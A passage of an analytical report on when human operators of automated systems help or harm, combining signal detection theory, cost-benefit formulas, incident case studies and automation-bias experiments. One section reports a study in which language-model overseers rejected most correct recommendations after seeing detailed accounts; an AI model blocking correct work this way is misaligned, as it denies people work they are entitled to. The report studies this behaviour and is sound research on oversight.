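The operator in the last row of the table is as confused as the one in the second, but a needless intervention loses one order instead of ten. This could happen if the shop replaced its cancel button with one that holds a change for a minute and then lets the operator release it. The confused operator then adds 0.20, more than the well-informed operator added with the cancel button. With the new button, the contribution of the improved system's operator rises from −0.44 to about +0.01.

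In the formula, f and C appear only as a product, so making each needless intervention a tenth as harmful has exactly the same effect as making needless interventions ten times rarer. Designing a button that does less harm when pressed needlessly may be much easier. It would be very hard to train a confused operator to cut needless interventions from 10% to 1% without also reducing the number of harmful changes they stop.

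This is a strong reason to give operators reversible interventions, with two caveats. First, holding a change may only postpone the harm, in which case B falls as well as C. In the shop example, B could fall from 100 to 33 before the confused operator's benefit vanished. Second, a mistake does little harm only if somebody notices it and undoes it in time. A driver who brakes needlessly on a motorway can release the pedal a second later, but the car behind may already have hit them.

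### Rare disasters and botched repairs

B should be the average harm avoided in the cases the operator actually stops, because those cases may not be typical. Suppose that 99 of every 100 harmful changes would lose 50 orders each and the hundredth would lose 5,050. The average is still 100. If the operator stops 60% of the smaller ones but never stops the hundredth, h is still 59.4%, but the operator saves only 0.297 orders per change. After subtracting 0.495 for needless interventions, the net benefit is −0.198. If an operator's main purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, a high detection rate for small faults is therefore poor evidence that the operator makes the system safer.

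The formula also leaves out the case where an operator correctly sees that something is wrong but chooses a remedy that makes it worse. If this happens in a fraction w of harmful cases and adds D units of harm each time, the net benefit falls by qwD. In the shop, if a botched repair loses another 50 orders in one harmful case out of ten, the net benefit falls by 0.05, which is half its original value. De Lemos's driver who brakes in mid-manoeuvre may be an example of this if there was a real danger, or may belong under f if there was not.

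Small errors in the estimates can also change the answer. The first operator in the table would do net harm if f were 6.1% instead of 5%, so estimating f for a real team takes a proper test rather than a guess.

### Why the operator cannot simply be more vigilant

Operators seldom know for certain that an action is harmful, so they must decide how much evidence is enough to intervene. Telling them to intervene at the first sign of trouble, an obvious response to a low h, means having them act on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two situations apart, called sensitivity, from how readily they act. Langer and colleagues propose using it to find out what makes human oversight effective.

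Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, explain the standard model. Applied to the shop, it runs as follows. Every change gives the operator some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Harmful changes give more on average, but the amounts vary, so the bell curves for harmful and harmless changes overlap. The operator intervenes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. Both follow from the rates of correct and needless interventions:

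d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a probability into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.64. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same two equations to study when language models act, with h as the rate at which they act when they should and f as the rate at which they act when they should not. The equations work for the shop if the operator stops every harmful change they try to stop. Otherwise h depends on both noticing harmful changes and stopping them in time. An operator who notices 75% of harmful changes and stops 80% of those in time also has an h of 0.6.

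The shop's operator has a d′ of 1.90 and a c of 0.70. If the operator lowers the threshold, more of both curves lies above it, so h and f both rise. The next table shows what the same operator achieves at different thresholds if one change in 100 is harmful, B is still 100 and C is still 10.

| Needless interventions (f) | Harmful changes stopped (h) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | +0.24 |
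| 5% | 60% | +0.105 |
| 10% | 73% | −0.26 |
| 20% | 85% | −1.13 |

The operator who stops 85% of harmful changes looks the most vigilant but does the most damage. Locke and Robinson give a formula for the best threshold. Under this formula, the shop's operator intervenes only when the evidence is at least (1 − q)C / (qB) times as likely to come from a harmful change as from a harmless one. This ratio is 9.9, the same as in the break-even condition. At this threshold, the operator stops only 40% of harmful changes and cancels 1.6% of harmless ones, but the benefit is more than twice the original.

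If K is zero, an operator with the best threshold can't do net harm, because never intervening is always an option and has a net benefit of zero. But at the best threshold, the operator may almost never intervene. After the unseen reconfiguration, d′ is only 0.76, and the operator can gain less than 0.001 orders per change. In the improved system, where d′ is still 1.90, an operator with the best threshold stops about 7% of harmful changes and gains 0.003 orders per change. Both gains are so small that almost any delay would outweigh them.

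So a confused operator does serious harm mainly by still acting on evidence that has become too weak. Stricter instructions can reduce the harm, but making the operator useful requires better evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, attributes poor monitoring partly to cues that are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems, and partly to people's attention, motivation and training. An unseen reconfiguration is a hidden cue, so even a more attentive operator would miss it.

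Operators may tend to intervene too often in reliable systems. Locke and Robinson note that people in laboratory tasks commonly move their threshold only part of the way from the midpoint to the best position. The shop's operator fits this pattern, with a c of 0.70 when the best value would be 1.21.

However, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low prevalence effect. If operators react to a more reliable system in the same way, h will fall when q falls, rather than staying at 0.6 as the third row of the first table supposes, and f may fall too. Feedback can also shift an operator's threshold for intervening. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people who received false negative feedback raised more false alarms than a control group, with no significant difference in sensitivity. A manager who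 reprimands an operator for one missed fault may get more needless interventions without improving the operator's judgement.

### Why a detection rate is not enough

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticise research on long periods of watching for relying on the share of targets that people detect. That share can fall because people see less well, which increases false alarms, or because they have become more cautious, which reduces them.

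The difference can decide whether oversight is worthwhile. If the shop's operator goes from stopping 60% of harmful changes to stopping 40%, the net benefit rises to +0.24 if needless interventions have fallen to 1.6%, but drops to −0.59 if they have risen to 10%. An employer who records only the detection rate cannot tell which has happened. Skinner and Giesbrecht add that when false alarms are close to zero from the start, even recording them does not help, because they can hardly fall further.

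The reverse problem occurred in a test of AI overseers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and one that broke exactly one of the user's requirements. The overseers could always see the reviews that exposed the mistake. Chen and colleagues varied how detailed an account the overseers saw of the checks behind each recommendation, to test whether an impressive account would make them gullible.

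The overseers rejected 99.3% of the wrong recommendations when they saw no account and 100% when they saw the most elaborate one, so h had almost no room to improve. But f rose steeply, with the most susceptible overseer going from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described greatly reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and the two most advanced models hardly changed their behaviour.

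Chen and colleagues attribute the change to a shift in the threshold. Because detection was so close to 100%, it is hard to rule out that the overseers also became worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, but the net benefit falls either way. Half of the recommendations in the test were wrong. An overseer that rejects most correct work would do much more harm in a system that errs once in 100 actions.

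Some systems have a second threshold, because software decides when to alert the operator. *Systems with Human Monitors* treats the software and the person as two observers whose errors partly coincide. Designers usually set the software's threshold to best balance the software's own detections and false alarms. According to the analysis, that setting is not best for the pair, and the pair's results depend heavily on how the person responds to alerts. Anyone estimating h and f should therefore measure them with the alerts the operator will actually receive.

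### Deciding when to ask for help

Cámara and colleagues studied software that prompts an operator for help, whereas the shop's operator watches and interrupts. They calculated when prompting the operator is worthwhile. Their example is the data system for wind and solar plants, to which either the software or an operator can add a computer. In their figures, adding it automatically lets the system process 80 more requests per second, and adding it manually 150 more. Either way, the extra computer costs a dollar an hour.

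The operator model has three parts: opportunity, willingness and capability. Opportunity means that the operator is on site and not busy, so the software can ask for help. Willingness is (10 − stress) / 10, where stress is rated from 0 to 10. Capability depends on the operator's training level, rated from 0 to 1. Capability is 1 if the training level is above 0.8, equal to the training level if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and a third of the training level if it is below 0.4.

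An operator's chance of success is willingness times capability. An operator with training of 0.6 and stress of 2 succeeds 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8). With training of 0.3 and the same stress, the operator succeeds 8% of the time.

In the operator-first strategy, the software sends the operator a text message and waits 50 seconds. If the new devices still have no computer to connect to, it adds one automatically, which takes another 10 seconds. The alternative is to use the automatic method straight away.

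Cámara and colleagues compare the strategies by treating the situation as a stochastic game, which is a game that proceeds in turns and involves chance. One player is the system together with its operator, and tries to collect as many points as possible. The other is the environment, which tries to keep the score down. Each turn earns

0.8 × (requests processed / maximum possible) + 0.2 × (1 − computers running / computers available).

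A program called a model checker then finds the highest expected total that the system can guarantee, whatever the environment does. Here the environment only advances the clock and doesn't work against the system, but the same method could handle a hostile environment. Cámara and colleagues ran the calculation over 200 units of time for many combinations of training and stress.

The automatic method always scored 112.75 because it does not depend on the operator. The operator-first strategy scored more than 140 with a fully trained, relaxed operator, but averaged only 114.66 across all combinations. Choosing the better strategy for each combination raised the average to 118.17. The operator-first strategy was better in 45% of combinations.

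The paper's reported average improvement of 8.93 points is the gap between the better and the worse choice for each combination. Compared with always using the automatic method, the gain is 5.42 points, or 4.8%. The averages also imply that asking the operator gains about 12 points in the combinations where it is the right choice and loses about 6 in the others, so most of the benefit comes from knowing when to ask.

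An operator can be surprisingly unreliable and still be worth asking. With enough training, the operator remains the better choice up to a stress level of 8, where the chance of success is at most one in five. This is because failure does little harm in the model. An operator who fails leaves the system as it was, and the automatic method, which Cámara and colleagues assume always works, takes over after a delay. In the terms of the shop example, C is small. A real operator might restart the wrong machine and lose data, and then asking someone with a one-in-five chance of success would be much harder to justify.

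The results provide little information about safety itself, because the score measures performance and running costs, and no outcome in the model injures anyone or damages equipment. The software decides when to ask the operator, so the model has no needless interventions and doesn't use f. Cámara and colleagues also assumed the formulas for willingness and capability instead of deriving them from data. For example, capability jumps sharply at a training level of 0.4, which largely explains why the model never selects operators with less training.

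The 45% figure is a share of the combinations they examined, so a company whose operators are all well trained would get a different one. They tested no people and left live experiments for future work. The paper's contribution is a method of calculation that anyone with better numbers can use.

Camara, Garlan and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems*, extended this work by building such a model of the operator into Rainbow, a framework for self-adaptive software. They argue that the decision to involve an operator should adapt too, because training, attention and ability vary between people and over time in the same person. Their experiments show that the outcome can also vary with the company's priorities and how it involves people. The same operator on the same system may therefore be worth asking at a company that cares mostly about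 performance but not at one that cares mostly about cost.

Members of the same group have since asked when helping the operator is worthwhile. Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*, weigh the benefit of explaining the system's behaviour against the delay this causes. Their example is a news website that may be under attack. Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021), in *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, do the same for advance notice of a task, which an operator may ignore.

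In the shop example, an explanation that restored the confused operator to the original h and f would raise the operator's net effect from −0.69 to +0.105 orders per change, a gain of 0.795. But the operator would be better than no operator only if the explanation itself lost the shop less than 0.105 orders per change.

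## What incidents show about operators and changed configurations

The web shop's figures are invented, and incident reports are an obvious place to look for real ones. They describe what operators saw, what they did and what followed. But investigators write them to explain a failure, and seldom ask whether the system would have done better with nobody watching. Four questions help to get that out of a report:

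1. Did the system change its own configuration, or did a person change it?
2. What could the operators see at the time?
3. Did their intervention help or hurt?
4. What would have happened without it?

An operator's effect on safety depends on what would have happened without the operator, which is easy to overlook. A crew that fails to save an aircraft has not made it less safe if it would have crashed anyway.

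The table gives short answers for seven cases. The last column is a judgement, since nobody can rerun an incident without the operators.

| Case | Did the system change itself? | What operators could see | Effect of their actions | Likely result of leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No, a technician left an update incomplete | Large, unexplained trading positions | Spread the fault before stopping it | Growing losses |
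| Reddit, early 2016 | Only its data | A slow site | Turned slowness into an outage | Slow comments |
| Reddit, August 2016 | Yes | Automation they had switched off | The switch-off did not last | No outage that day |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Yes | The new mode's name, but wrong speeds | Stalled the aircraft | Unclear, as the autopilot was off |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | It changed one setting, repeatedly | Many conflicting warnings | One crew recovered, two did not | A crash |
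| Qantas 72, 2008 | No, it obeyed false data | Conflicting displays, some of them correct | Landed the aircraft | Further danger |
| AWS, 2025 | Yes | Failing addresses, then a backlog | Restored service | A longer outage |

### Knight Capital's missing update

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US financial regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

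Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once activated the old code, so a marked order started the new program on seven servers and the old one on the eighth. The old program was originally able to stop once an order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted how much had been filled and did not retest the program. The eighth server therefore kept trading, and the router made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

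Senior staff saw a huge position building up when the market opened but could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. They had better evidence in 97 emails that an internal system had sent to staff before the market opened. The emails mentioned the router and an error called "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old program. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem.

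In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. The fault was that an eighth server lacked the code, so removing it made the other seven behave the same way. The removal would have been sensible if the new code had been faulty. The SEC says the removal "worsened the problem" but does not estimate how much of the loss it caused.

Even so, Knight needed people watching, because the router had no automatic limit to halt it and the eighth server would have gone on trading until somebody intervened. The staff made the problem worse before they ended it. A better option was to disconnect the router from the market, which they could have done without knowing which server was at fault. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to do so.

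The Knight incident is good evidence that people can do damage when they are wrong about a configuration. But the router never reconfigured itself, so the incident does not show that self-reconfiguring systems make such mistakes more common.

### Two outages at Reddit

Software that repairs or resizes itself adds a complication, because it may respond to the operator's action. Williams, then head of Reddit's infrastructure team, describes two examples from 2016 in his talk *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*.

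Early that year, a major news event drew so many comments to one discussion that it slowed comment processing across Reddit. Engineers moved the discussion to its own queue, but earlier comments were still waiting in the old one, so replies began to arrive before the comments they answered. The site's repair software detected the gaps and kept adding requests to rebuild the discussion. These requests soon filled the memory of the system that handled all of the site's queues, and other actions on the site stopped working too. Engineers had to restart that system, losing everything in it.

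If they had left the discussion alone, comments would have stayed slow. This is the clearest example among the seven cases of an intervention doing more harm than good, and the harm came from hidden state, the comments left in the old queue. The incident only loosely counts as self-reconfiguration, since the software was rebuilding data and not changing its own structure.

The August outage was a case of true self-reconfiguration because it involved an autoscaler, which starts and stops servers as traffic changes. The autoscaler got its list of working servers from a separate program, ZooKeeper. Engineers had stopped the autoscaler so that it could not interfere while they moved the list to new machines. But Puppet, a tool that checked every half hour that software was in its prescribed state, restarted it. About a third of the servers had already moved off the old list, which the autoscaler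 was still reading, so it treated them as unhealthy and shut them down.

*Why Reddit was down on Aug 11* quotes a statement by Reddit that this took 16 seconds. The site was down for an hour and a half and slow for another hour and a half. Some of the lost machines had held copies of frequently used data, and their replacements started empty, so the databases had to handle far more requests than usual.

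The engineers at first correctly believed that the autoscaler was off, because they had switched it off themselves. This was the right decision, since a running autoscaler would have shut down the migrated servers even sooner. It failed because a second automatic loop switched the autoscaler back on within half an hour. A person could not have stepped in within 16 seconds. Williams concludes that software that can do so much damage should check its own actions, for example by refusing to shut down a large share of the servers at once.

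The accounts of this outage disagree. *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11* dates it to 2017, but The Register reported it on 16 August 2016. The Register wrote that Puppet had switched ZooKeeper back on. In Williams's first-hand account, the autoscaler was switched back on, which explains why the servers disappeared. A reader who relied on The Register would not learn that the automation had shut down healthy servers.

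### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators, the BEA, who found that inconsistent speed readings led to the autopilot disconnecting and "a reconfiguration to alternate law", a backup mode of the flight-control software.

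In its normal mode, an Airbus A330 prevents pilots from stalling it. A stall happens when air meets the wings at too steep an angle and they lose lift. In another mode, called alternate law, pilots lose this protection and get only a warning. The pilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

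De Lemos uses the crash as an example of pilots acting on a wrong or incomplete picture, and much of the evidence fits. The aircraft reconfigured itself, and pulling the nose up was more dangerous in the new mode than in the old one. But the crew had some awareness of the change. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one pilot said they had lost the speeds and then mentioned alternate law, the new mode.

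Knowing the name of the mode was not enough to tell the pilots what was happening to the aircraft. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the A330 did not directly show them the angle at which air was meeting the wings. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, yet the pilot at the controls mostly kept pulling the nose up. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the BEA thought that startle and shock when the autopilot disconnected could explain the excessive first inputs. A clearer indicator of the mode might therefore have made little difference.

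It is harder to say what would have happened without the pilots. The aircraft was already rolling to the right in turbulence with no autopilot, so it probably could not have flown on by itself for long. But the speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. Gentle corrections that kept the nose and engine power near their cruise settings would probably have been enough until the correct reading returned. The pilots did much worse than a crew that made only those corrections would have. That doesn't show the aircraft would have been safer without pilots, unless its software could have kept it flying without reliable speed readings.

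### The 737 MAX and the flight before the crash

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor again gave the aircraft's software false readings, but this time the software was causing the harm and the pilots were trying to stop it. The software, called MCAS, lowered the nose by adjusting the horizontal surface at the tail. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, one defective sensor caused it to do this repeatedly.

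*Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a study for the US aviation regulator based on official accident reports, describes how warnings for several different conditions went off within seconds of each other. The pilots had not been trained on MCAS and could not have diagnosed the sensor fault from the information they had. The captain countered the software's inputs while the first officer struggled to find the right checklist. The aircraft crashed after about 11 minutes, killing all 189 people on board.

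The Indonesian investigators found that nothing in the cockpit immediately linked the movement of the tail surface to the correct procedure (reproduced in AirInsight). They also criticised Boeing, writing that MCAS's design and certification "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control" (quoted in Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019).

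Another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight, Lion Air 43. The captain noticed that his display disagreed with the first officer's and chose to fly manually. The crew eventually recognised that the tail surface was moving without a command and dealt with it. They did not know about MCAS either, but the procedure for a runaway tail surface works whatever is moving it.

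This comparison is the closest these cases come to an experiment, though the crews differed in more than one way. It suggests that h, the chance of a successful intervention, was well above zero but far too low to rely on. The crashes are poor evidence that the pilots did more harm than good, because without the pilots MCAS would have kept pushing the nose down and the aircraft would presumably have crashed sooner.

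Telling pilots about the MCAS software did not prevent a second crash. After the Lion Air crash, the US regulator issued an emergency directive telling pilots what to do. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had the same kind of sensor failure, and its crew tried four times to engage the autopilot. The Ethiopian investigators speculated that the crew had taken the directive to mean that MCAS would stay off while the autopilot was on. The American investigators thought that the directive was clear and that the crew had not followed it. Chandra and colleagues had to reconcile several official versions of the crew's actions, because the American and French investigators both disputed parts of the Ethiopian report.

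MCAS fits the definition of self-reconfiguration only loosely. It changed a setting without a command from the pilots, but it worked as its designers intended, and the structure of the software stayed the same. Nobody had told the Lion Air pilots about MCAS. Boeing has since changed it so that it acts only if two sensors agree, acts only once on a false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can overcome with the control column.

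### Rescues without a diagnosis

Qantas Flight 72, another A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet on 7 October 2008 when one of its three units for measuring speed, angle and position began to produce false readings. According to the Australian investigators' final report, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight-control computers responded to the false data by pitching the aircraft down. Many passengers were not wearing seat belts, and 12 people were seriously injured.

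The captain was already flying by hand because the autopilot had disconnected about two minutes earlier. His screens were full of warnings, many of them false, and he never worked out the cause. But he noticed that the first officer's display and the standby instruments were still correct, so he flew by those. He judged that none of the warnings needed urgent action. The aircraft pitched down a second time, less severely, and the crew landed at the nearest suitable airport in case it happened again.

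The pilots did not prevent the injuries in the first dive, but leaving the aircraft to itself would have been dangerous, because the autopilot was off and the computers could still act on false data. The case involves a wrong command rather than a changed configuration, so it is useful mainly for comparison with Air France 447, which also lost its autopilot in cruise because of bad data. The Qantas captain had a set of correct instruments and was flying in calm air, while the Air France pilots were in turbulence and their left-hand and standby speed displays were both wrong.

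People sometimes have evidence that the software lacks. After an engine failed on Qantas Flight 32 in 2010, the crew spent 50 minutes working through messages from the aircraft's monitoring system. Passengers had reported seeing a fuel leak, and the crew had confirmed it. The crew decided not to follow the system's guidance on transferring fuel. That decision was correct because the engine failure had damaged a fuel tank.

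Chandra and colleagues conclude that experienced crews handled failures better. They caution that the regulator chose the five accidents they studied, and that the less experienced crews also had less time and may have been working in a second language.

In a study of 20 incidents that airline crews had reported to a US safety database, about half of the crews had trouble diagnosing the fault, and nearly all were unable to fix it in flight. Most turned back or landed somewhere else. So pilots often make a flight safer without understanding what has gone wrong, by choosing an action that works for almost any fault. Aircraft usually have an airport to divert to, but many software systems have no equivalent unless somebody builds one.

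### Engineers repairing Amazon's cloud

The strongest case for keeping human operators comes from an outage at Amazon Web Services, the cloud company whose servers run a large share of the internet. On the night of 19 October 2025, one of its regions in Virginia lost access to DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. The company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened.

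Automatic software keeps the database's internet address pointing to working machines. A planner regularly writes a new list of machines, and three separate programs called enactors put the lists into effect. That night, while one enactor was running unusually slowly, a second put a much newer list into effect and began to delete old ones. The slow enactor had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but this was no longer true when it reached the database's main address, and it replaced the new list with its old one. The second enactor then deleted that old list, which left the address with no machines to point to.

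So the enactor acted on an outdated picture of the system, as de Lemos expects human operators to do.

Deleting the list in use had left every enactor unable to apply a new one, so the software could not recover on its own. Engineers identified the source of the problem after 50 minutes and had restored the address after two hours and 37 minutes.

By then the failure had spread to the software that manages the physical servers. This software has to renew its claim on each server regularly, and so many claims had lapsed that new ones expired before it could finish the work. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They tried several remedies, then limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines. About 75 minutes later, the software had restored all its claims.

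The third problem was automation that removed healthy equipment. New servers went into service before their network settings arrived, so they failed health checks and then passed them. Software responded by taking working capacity away from customers. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., which ended the errors it was causing, and turned it back on that afternoon.

Without the engineers, the database's address would have stayed empty and the server manager would have stayed stuck. The health checks, however, might have stabilized on their own once the delay in network settings ended at 10:36, so switching off the automatic response may have spared customers about an hour of errors.

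AWS had good reason to present its staff as competent, and it did not explain in its summary whether any of the failed remedies made things worse. But people were almost certainly needed. The system was truly reconfiguring itself, and it needed people only after it had reached a state its designers had not foreseen, as de Lemos describes. His conclusion did not follow in this case, because leaving the system alone would have been worse. The outage was costly, but the engineers had time to be careful, because another ten minutes of diagnosis would not have made the harm irreversible, as it could in a falling aircraft. Afterwards, AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

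### How often pilots keep flights safe

Individual cases cannot show how often operators help. Researchers at NASA have tried to estimate this for airline pilots. Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, sets out what he calls a thought experiment. It uses three figures:

- Airline jets made 244 million departures worldwide between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents.
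- Human error plays a part in 70% to 80% of accidents. The higher figure gives 310 accidents.
- Pilots deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights, which gives about 48.8 million flights.

*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), published by the pilots' union ALPA, reports that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed (48.8 million interventions divided by 310 accidents).

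The calculation compares every malfunction that pilots dealt with to only those human errors that ended in an accident. A malfunction that needs a pilot's attention may be as minor as a faulty indicator, and most would not have led to a crash, so the figure does not mean that pilots prevent 157,000 accidents for each one they cause. On the other hand, "human error" can include mistakes by people other than pilots, so 310 is probably too high for pilots alone.

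Even if pilots were to blame for all 310 accidents, they would have prevented more accidents than they caused if more than one in 157,000 of the malfunctions would have ended in an accident without them. That is very likely, at least in today's aircraft. But manufacturers design these aircraft on the assumption that a pilot will deal with malfunctions, so the calculation can't settle whether an aircraft designed to fly without one would be safer.

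### Why the record makes operators look worse

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) uses an example from the Second World War to show how much accident statistics leave out. The military wanted to add armour to its aircraft where returning planes had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes hit in other places had not come back, so those places needed the armour. Accident investigators have the opposite gap in their data, because they study the flights that went wrong and rarely look at those that a pilot kept safe.

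Operators contribute to the gap. Pilots and air traffic controllers told Holbrook and colleagues that they see adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job, so they don't report it. Few people would have heard of the rescue of Lion Air 43 if the aircraft's next flight had not crashed. The Lion Air 43 crew did not record in the aircraft's log that they had used the procedure for a runaway tail surface, and investigators listed this omission among the factors that contributed to the crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*.

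A small calculation shows how misleading such records can be. Suppose a company's operators prevent 90 outages in a year and cause 10. The company investigates every outage but hears about only one rescue in 30. Its files will contain ten cases of harm and three rescues, so the operators will seem to do harm in 77% of cases, although they prevented nine times as many outages as they caused. In general,

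recorded rescues / recorded harms = (actual rescues / actual harms) × (share of rescues reported / share of harms reported).

In the example, this is 9 × (1/30) / 1 = 0.3. A company that knows roughly how many rescues go unreported can use the equation to correct its records.

The bias can also favour operators. Needless cancellations at the web shop lost it thousands of orders in total, but no single one would have led to an investigation. Incident files are therefore a poor source for estimating either h or f. To estimate h, the company also needs to know how often the operator missed something harmful that did too little damage for anyone to notice. To estimate f, it needs to know how often the operator correctly left the system alone, which nobody records.

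Rescues also tend to become public only when they are incomplete. The public learned about the AWS engineers' work because the outage had lasted hours, and about the Qantas captain's because passengers had been hurt. If an engineer had noticed the slow enactor and paused it in time, there would have been no outage and no public summary.

Routine data can fill part of the gap. Holbrook's team took records from 1,000 flights, half of which were flying too fast at 1,000 feet on approach. A machine learning program identified the conditions that tended to come before this problem. The researchers then looked for flights that had met those conditions but slowed down in time, and found examples in which the pilot had reset the speed or reduced the rate of descent early. They also needed interviews, because the data didn't show why the pilots had done this. A cloud company could search its logs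 in the same way for times when an outage was developing but never happened, and ask the engineers on duty what they had done.

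## Experiments on missed failures and misplaced trust

Researchers can estimate h and f from experiments but not from incident files, because in an experiment they decide beforehand which of the system's outputs will be wrong and record every response.

An overseer may miss a failure that the system did not flag, follow a wrong recommendation, or override a correct one. Psychologists call it "complacency" when people monitor a system too loosely because it usually works. "Automation bias" is a broader term for relying on an automated aid instead of looking for information and thinking it through. It can lead people to miss problems the aid did not report (omission errors) and to follow instructions they could have seen were wrong (commission errors).

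### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

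After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the varying one. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was, so monitoring was not too hard in itself. People who also had to steer and manage fuel apparently stopped looking at the part of the screen that seemed to need no attention. An employer who gives an overseer other duties recreates these conditions.

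### What an automated aid adds and takes away

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid to test whether complacency is just ordinary inattention, which people would also show without automation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the difference between the groups as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits.

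The full figures are less one-sided. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had an aid that announced the events and told them what to press, but it missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

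The table shows the average number of correct responses. The aid could not press buttons, so its column shows the score it would have had if software had carried out its instructions. The 6.0 is the total minus Skitka's other averages.

| Events | Aid acting alone | People without the aid | People with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 with no announcement | 0 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
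| 6 with a wrong instruction | 0 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 88 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. (Skitka's text gives the aided group's success rate as 65%, but her own average comes to 59%.) People with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although a quick look at the gauges would have shown that each one was wrong.

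People with the aid still did better overall. They gave 11.2 more correct responses on 88 of the events and 6.2 fewer on the other 12. If an error on one of those 12 did more than 1.8 times as much harm as an error on one of the 88, the aid increased the total harm.

Comparing the aided people with the aid acting alone better addresses whether to have an overseer. People corrected 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures but got 5.0 of the other 88 events wrong, so they made only 0.6 fewer errors per 100 events than the aid alone. Not all of those 5.0 errors were deliberate overrides, since people were also busy with the joystick. The overseers would have a clear advantage if the aid's failures were the dangerous events.

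People estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it either. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tested some remedies on 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a second person to help monitor made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. Telling people about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 but did not help them notice unannounced events. This makes sense because a person who has learned to distrust instructions still has no cue when no instruction comes.

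### Why people miss rare faults more often

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. It is partly a reasonable response to the odds, because the rarer faults are, the stronger the evidence should be before a person reacts.

The signal detection model shows how large this effect can be. Take an observer with the sensitivity of the web shop's operator (d′ = 1.90) who regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a fraction q of actions are faulty, the observer makes the fewest errors by placing the threshold

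ln[(1 − q) / q] / d′

standard deviations above the midpoint between the two curves. This observer catches 83% of faults when half of all actions are faulty, 42% when one in ten is, and only 7% when one in 100 is. Neither the faults nor the observer's eyesight has changed. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the threshold should be lower, so an observer who responds only to how rare faults are will miss too many.

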